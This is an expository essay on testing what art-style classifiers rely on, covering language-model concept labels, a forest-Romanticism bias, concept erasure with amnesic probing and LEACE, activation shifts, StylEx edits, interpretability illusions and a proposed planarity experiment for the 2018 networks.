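Having historians label every concept is slow, so Limpijankit and colleagues also tried automatic labels. In their best method, a language model described the 20 patches where a concept was strongest, then summarised its descriptions. These labels were usually more specific than a list of associated words, but they could make a concept seem clearer than it was. For one concept, the historians wrote "no discernible correlation; human figures", while the automatic label described shadowed figures in dim interiors, strong backlighting and tense moments.

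This concern applies to *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent* (Walton and Harth, 2026), which relies on language models for its labels. Walton and Harth trained a network on 39,353 museum paintings and described each painting as a sparse, non-negative mixture of 1,000 concepts. For each concept, language models read the curators' texts for the 40 closest paintings and wrote a label. The models then used these labels to write a stylistic description of a new painting, citing the concepts behind each sentence.

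The citations let an art historian check where a description comes from, which a style prediction alone doesn't allow. But the instructions called for high scores for passages about line, colour and composition, and low scores for passages about subject matter. A concept that groups paintings by subject could therefore get a label that sounds purely formal. The researchers' main example is a concept for low horizons and billowing clouds, strongest in landscapes by Richard Wilson and Aelbert Cuyp. This concept may describe a way of composing a picture or just detect landscapes with a lot of sky.

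This network was also trained to reproduce text about each painting's date, culture and artist. If its concepts lined up with historical periods, that would not be a discovery like the one claimed in 2018, because its training data included the dates.

### Forests and Romanticism

The art historians on the Columbia team examined cases where they and the model disagreed. One problem was that a single concept could combine several kinds of image. When Qwen3 correctly labelled a John Singer Sargent painting as Realism, most of the historians thought its most active concept was irrelevant, because the example patches didn't look like Realism or show anything in the painting. After looking longer, they noticed that the patches and the painting had similar contrasts of light and dark. The model may connect different aspects of a concept with different styles.

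Such mixtures could also result from using too few concepts. The researchers chose 128, partly so that people could inspect them all. With 512, the effective number of predicted styles per concept in layer 30 fell from 2.4 to 1.9, so some of the mixed concepts had probably split into more specific ones. Mixed concepts therefore don't yet show that the model itself treats the combined images as one thing.

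The other problem was that the model relied on content. One concept consisted of trees and forests, and the historians described it only in those terms. Its strongest patches came from several styles, most often Realism, but the model classified such patches as Romanticism far too often. The association makes some sense because nature is central to much Romantic art, but a model that treats forests as a sign of Romanticism will misclassify the many paintings of other styles that contain them.

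The historians' relevance ratings might not expose this bias. A historian may reasonably call a forest in a Romantic painting relevant, even if the model would label any painting with a forest as Romanticism. A better test would compare how often the model labels Realist paintings with and without forests as Romanticism.

The historians note that style in art history covers what a work represents as well as its form, so using content is not always a mistake. Most of the 128 concepts seemed to them to be united by form, content or both, and relatively few by a particular style. The Rococo concept, one of the clearest style concepts, also consisted mainly of female subjects.

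These findings weaken the 2018 claim that style representations "rule out subject matter", but don't directly refute it. Vision-language models learn from text that mostly describes what pictures show, so they may depend on content more than a network trained only on style labels. The same method would work on a style-trained network like the 2018 one. If its activations also yielded a forest concept, and removing that concept lowered the score for Romanticism, the claim would be wrong for that network too.

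The choice of five styles may also have influenced the forest result. If Impressionism had been an option, many of those patches might have been classified as Impressionist instead. The six historians also belonged to the research team, so they knew what the team hoped to find. Mixing in random concepts only partly solves this problem, because historians can easily recognise a concept as a control when it plainly isn't in the painting. Historians from outside the team could repeat both studies with WikiArt's full range of styles, and with controls that are visible in the painting but have little weight in the model's choice.

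## Testing whether the network uses an axis

A researcher who finds an axis that correlates with planar/recessional ratings might make any of three claims.

- Correlation: paintings further along the axis tend to have higher ratings.
- Readability: a probe can predict the ratings from the activations.
- Reliance: the style scores would change if a painting's depth changed and everything else about it stayed the same.

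Elgammal and colleagues showed that axes of the latent space correlate with external concepts, and Cetinić's retrained models suggest that such concepts can be read from a network's features. Neither study tested whether the network uses this information to classify style. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show which direction, if any, the network uses.

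A network can also rely on information that is hard to decode. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied image networks that count objects. They copied activations from one image into another to see whether the count changed. In the middle layers, replacing activations at the objects' positions strongly affected the count, although probes decoded it poorly from those positions. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing the activations had no effect.

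### From an axis to a style score

If a layer feeds the style scores directly, researchers can calculate how much an axis affects each score. The score for style c is w_c·h plus a constant, where h lists the painting's activations and w_c lists the weights for that style. Moving h a distance d along an axis v changes the score by d × (w_c·v).

If positions on one axis have a standard deviation of 3 and w_c·v is 0.1, a move of one standard deviation changes the score by 0.3. If another axis has a standard deviation of 1 and w_c·v is 2, a move of one standard deviation changes the score by 2. The first axis has nine times the variance of the second but less than a sixth of the effect on the score. Against a rival style whose score stays fixed, the odds change by a factor of 1.35 on the first axis and 7.4 on the second. An axis that raised all twenty scores equally would not change any prediction,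 because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

The 2018 networks have a rectifier between the 512 activations and the scores, so only units with positive activations affect the scores. The effect of a step along the axis therefore varies between paintings, as TCAV sensitivities do. A unit can also switch on partway through a step. Suppose a step adds 0.6 to a unit whose weight for Baroque is 2. If the unit is already active, the Baroque score rises by 1.2, but if it starts at −0.3, it ends at 0.3 and the score rises by only 0.6. Anyone with the saved activations and the final layer's weights can compute the effect for every painting.

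Differences among twenty scores can depend on at most 19 directions at once, so for small steps from any given painting, at least 493 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on the prediction. The first principal axis probably does have an effect, because it carries much of the variance in a layer trained to separate styles, and training tends to align the final weights with the class averages. But even a large effect would show only that the network uses the axis, not that it uses the planar/recessional distinction. In the fine-tuned AlexNet, the planar/recessional ratings share 24% of their variance with the first axis, and the effect on the scores could come from the other 76% of the axis's variance.

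### Removing a direction

To test a direction by removal, researchers give every painting the same position along it and remeasure the classifier's accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of this test for language models.

1. Train a linear probe to predict a concept, and remove the directions it uses.
2. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does clearly better than always guessing the most common answer.
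3. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its accuracy.
4. Remove the same number of random directions for comparison.
5. Supply the concept again as an extra input and retrain the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing concept can account for the loss.

In the language model BERT, removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also predict with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, so the model did not need it at that point.

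Step 1 can remove far too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For fine-grained parts of speech, the procedure made 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 4.9%, so the test gave no evidence that the network relies on part-of-speech information. The result was the same for grammatical relations.

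The earlier example of properties A and B shows why removing a probe's direction may not remove the concept. A moves a painting along (1, 0) and B moves it along (0.71, 0.71), while the probe for A measures (1, −1). Two paintings with B = +1 but different values of A lie at (1.71, 0.71) and (−0.29, 0.71). Projecting out (1, −1) moves them to (1.21, 1.21) and (0.21, 0.21). They still differ, so another probe can partly recover A.

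Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this by whitening the activations, projecting out whatever correlates with the concept, and undoing the whitening. For a single rating, the three steps reduce to

h′ = h − c × (β·(h − μ))/(β·c),

where μ is the average painting, c lists each activation's covariance with the rating, and β contains the weights of the best linear probe. In the example, β is (1, −1) and c is (1, 0). LEACE measures A with the probe but subtracts it along the direction in which A moves paintings. Both paintings land at (0.71, 0.71), with B intact.

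After LEACE is applied, no linear probe can predict the rating with lower squared error than a constant guess, and no other linear method achieves this while changing the representations less on average. In the 2025 rerun, LEACE removed fine-grained parts of speech with 45 directions. Accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% after random removal. Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised prediction loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while random removal left it unchanged. An older method raised it to 3.26, which would have exaggerated the model's reliance on part-of-speech information.

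Side effects also occur in models that process images. *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) tested whether removing a direction from a vision-language model's activations would eliminate an object from the model's description of a picture. Removing one direction eliminated the object in 86% of cases but preserved only 14% of the rest of the description. Removing a random direction of matched size eliminated the object in 0.7% of cases.

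The 2018 activations come from before the rectifier. Applying LEACE there could let the rectifier recover information that no linear probe can read. It is better to apply LEACE after the rectifier, because the style scores are weighted sums of the rectified values and would then all be uncorrelated with the ratings.

A harder problem is that planarity differs between styles. If Baroque paintings are more recessional than Renaissance ones, removing planarity also brings the two styles closer together, even if the network tells them apart by colour. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a method that limits this damage. The control suggested for probes also works here, with LEACE run on ratings shuffled within each style. If accuracy falls as much as it does with the real ratings, the loss is not evidence of how the network treats depth within a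 style.

It is also unclear what a painting without planarity would be. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, restricts LEACE to concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom, and calls erasure ill-defined for a change between two positive states. Planar and recessional are two such states. LEACE would give every painting the average value on this axis, but a painting with that value would still have an arrangement in depth.

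### Shifting activations along an axis

Shifting activations along an axis works better for a concept with two ends. Researchers add d × v to a painting's activations, where v is the axis's direction and d runs from, say, −2 to +2 standard deviations, and record how the style probabilities change. If a shift moves the activations beyond the range found in real paintings, the network may respond in ways it never does in practice.

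The usual control is to shift by the same distance in random directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Shifting along one direction had an effect 38 standard deviations above the average for 100 random directions. But a probe restricted to that direction distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%. A search for the direction that best separates the tasks would therefore have missed this one, despite its large effect.

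For the 2018 networks, random directions drawn from all 512 dimensions would be too weak a control, because nearly all the variation between paintings lies in ten dimensions or fewer. A fairer control would draw random directions from those few dimensions. If the first axis had no more effect than these random directions, it would have no special role in classification.

### Changing one property of the image

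Shifts in activation space can't identify what in a painting moves it along the axis. For that, researchers need pairs of images that differ in one property. Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, introduced StylEx, which searches for such properties automatically. (The "style" in its name refers to the internal coordinates of an image generator, not to artistic style.)

1. Train a generator to rebuild images, with a penalty whenever the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original.
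2. Change one coordinate of the generator at a time, and measure the average effect on the score of a chosen class.
3. Keep the coordinate with the largest effect, set aside the images it already affects strongly, and search again with the rest.
4. Show people the images before and after each change, so that they can name the property.

For a classifier that judged whether a face looked old or young, everyone who described the top property used the word "glasses". For a classifier of wild cat species, changing up to ten properties reversed the prediction for 66.7% of images, but only 18.9% when the generator was trained without the classifier. For a classifier of cats and dogs, changing ten properties reversed the prediction for only 25% of images, and changing 40 reversed it for 94%. Lang and colleagues stress that the edits explain the classifier and not the world, so glasses may raise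 the predicted age without affecting a person's actual age.

StylEx finds the properties that its generator separates, and planarity may not be one of them. For example, a generator coordinate that makes the depicted space look flatter might also darken the picture. To test a concept chosen in advance, researchers have to design the edits themselves.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used this method on photographs of birds in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. They changed the background but kept the bird, and measured how much the original prediction's score dropped. They then ran the original photograph through the network again, replacing the activations at the background's positions with those from the edited photograph, one layer at a time. In early layers, the replacement reproduced most of the drop. It typically stopped working about 60%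 of the way through the network, by which time the background's influence had spread to other positions.

Tests that change only part of a picture or layer can miss a cue's effect, because the cue can still influence the prediction after the place where it entered no longer does. Blurring patches of the picture itself, as in the study of Qwen3, avoids this problem but removes every property of a region at once.

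### Directions that mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated one BERT unit followed different patterns in different sources. They were about the meaning of songs in text from the question-and-answer site Quora, seemed to be about historical events with dates in Wikipedia, and described people taking objects from pockets and briefcases in novels. The paper also examined the top ten sentences for a sample of units and directions. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the units and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

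Sentences that lie close together in BERT's activation space tend to have similar meanings, so the far end of almost any direction contains similar sentences. The same could easily be true of paintings. Researchers may learn little about an axis from finding one end full of Monets, since one artist's works tend to lie together anyway. They could also show art historians the extreme paintings from random directions, and keep each direction fixed while looking at its ends in Artchive, WikiArt and a museum collection.

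Reducing the dimensions can also mislead. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match brackets, then kept only a few dimensions of the values that one layer uses to compute attention. With four dimensions, the reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was almost always right, but the reduced model often made different predictions. Models trained on computer code showed a similar gap.

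Elgammal and colleagues kept the components that explained 95% of the variance, but did not report whether these were enough to reproduce the networks' style predictions. Anyone with the networks could test this by rebuilding each painting's activations from those components, running the final layer, and comparing the predictions with the originals. The test should include paintings unlike the training set, such as amateur works, because a match on WikiArt alone might not hold elsewhere.

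Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing activations along a direction can alter the output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. This illusion can arise when the direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the concept but can't affect the output, and a dormant part, which can affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

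In a hypothetical layer with two units, the first is +1 for planar paintings and −1 for recessional ones, but has zero weight in a style score. The second has a weight of 1 but is 0 for every painting, so every painting scores 0. Position along the direction (0.71, 0.71) correlates perfectly with planarity, because a planar painting at (1, 0) has position 0.71 and a recessional one at (−1, 0) has position −0.71. Giving the recessional painting the planar one's position means adding 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which moves it to (0, 1). Its score rises from 0 to 1, although real planar paintings score 0.

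The direction passes a correlation test and an intervention test, even though the network does not use planarity. Researchers can expose this problem by dropping the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the intervention. Only (0, 1) remains, and because both paintings have position 0 on it, the effect disappears.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model, in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how often it matters. Principal axes should be less vulnerable than directions that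 researchers optimise for their effect on the output, because a dormant direction has almost no variance and can contribute little to an axis chosen for high variance.

The experiments of Bolukbasi, Friedman and Makelov all used models of language or code, as did those with amnesic probing and LEACE. Nobody knows how common these illusions are in style classifiers, although the two-unit example could arise in any network.

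### A planarity test for the 2018 networks

The 2018 study includes none of these tests. Its claim that the networks rely on form is based on the shape of a plot. The following experiment would test whether the networks respond to planarity and whether that response depends on the first axis.

1. Choose 200 figurative paintings by 100 artists whose work is not in the training set. For each one, use an image-editing model to rearrange the figures, so that a group receding along a diagonal stands side by side, or the reverse. Keep the same people, clothing, colours and brushwork. For some of the pictures, have a painter make both versions by hand, so that the result can't depend on traces left by the software.
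2. Make a sham edit of each painting that changes about as much of the image but not the depth, for example by swapping two figures who stand in the same plane.
3. Have art historians who don't know the purpose rate every image separately on Wölfflin's five pairs, and judge its subject and date. Keep an edit only if the planar/recessional rating changes by at least 1.5 points and everything else stays nearly constant.
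4. Run all the images through the networks. Measure how the edit changes the gap between the scores of the painting's own style and its closest rival, and subtract the change from the sham edit.
5. Measure how far the edit moves the painting along the first axis. Then give the original painting the edited version's position on that axis, leave its other activations alone, and recalculate the scores.

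The last step adapts Wang and Lu's measure to an axis. The share of the effect that the axis carries is

(original gap − gap after replacing the axis position)/(original gap − gap after editing the image).

If Baroque leads High Renaissance by 3 points in the original image, 1 point in the edited image and 2.6 points after the replacement, the edit lowers the lead by 2 points and the replacement lowers it by 0.4, so the share is 20%. The network would be responding to planarity, but mostly through directions other than the axis.

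The 2018 correlations also give a prediction to test. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and AlexNet's correlation of 0.49 comes entirely from a response to planarity, an edit that changes the rating by 1.5 points should move a painting by 0.49 × 1.5/1.2, or about 0.6 standard deviations, along the axis. A much smaller movement would suggest that the correlation comes mainly from something else.

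| Style scores | Position on the first axis | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes, and carries most of the effect | The network uses planarity through this axis |
| Change | Hardly changes | The network uses planarity through other directions |
| Hardly change | Changes | The axis responds to planarity, but this has little effect on the prediction |
| Hardly change | Hardly changes | The axis follows something that usually accompanies planarity, such as abstraction |

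If the effect varied between artists with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 artists would give a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Repeating the test on retrained networks would show whether the result holds for style classifiers more generally or only for one set of weights.

Step 3 may be the hardest. If art historians find that flattening a scene always makes it look less unified as well, few edits will be usable, and it may be impossible to change planarity alone. The test also can't cover abstract art, which has no figures to rearrange. That is a serious gap, because the contrast between figurative and abstract painting is the main rival explanation of the first axis.

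The same method could test the claim that the networks "rule out subject matter". A painter or an editing model would turn the saints in an altarpiece into market traders, keeping the poses, colours and arrangement in depth. If the Renaissance scores fell much further than after a sham edit, the claim would be wrong.
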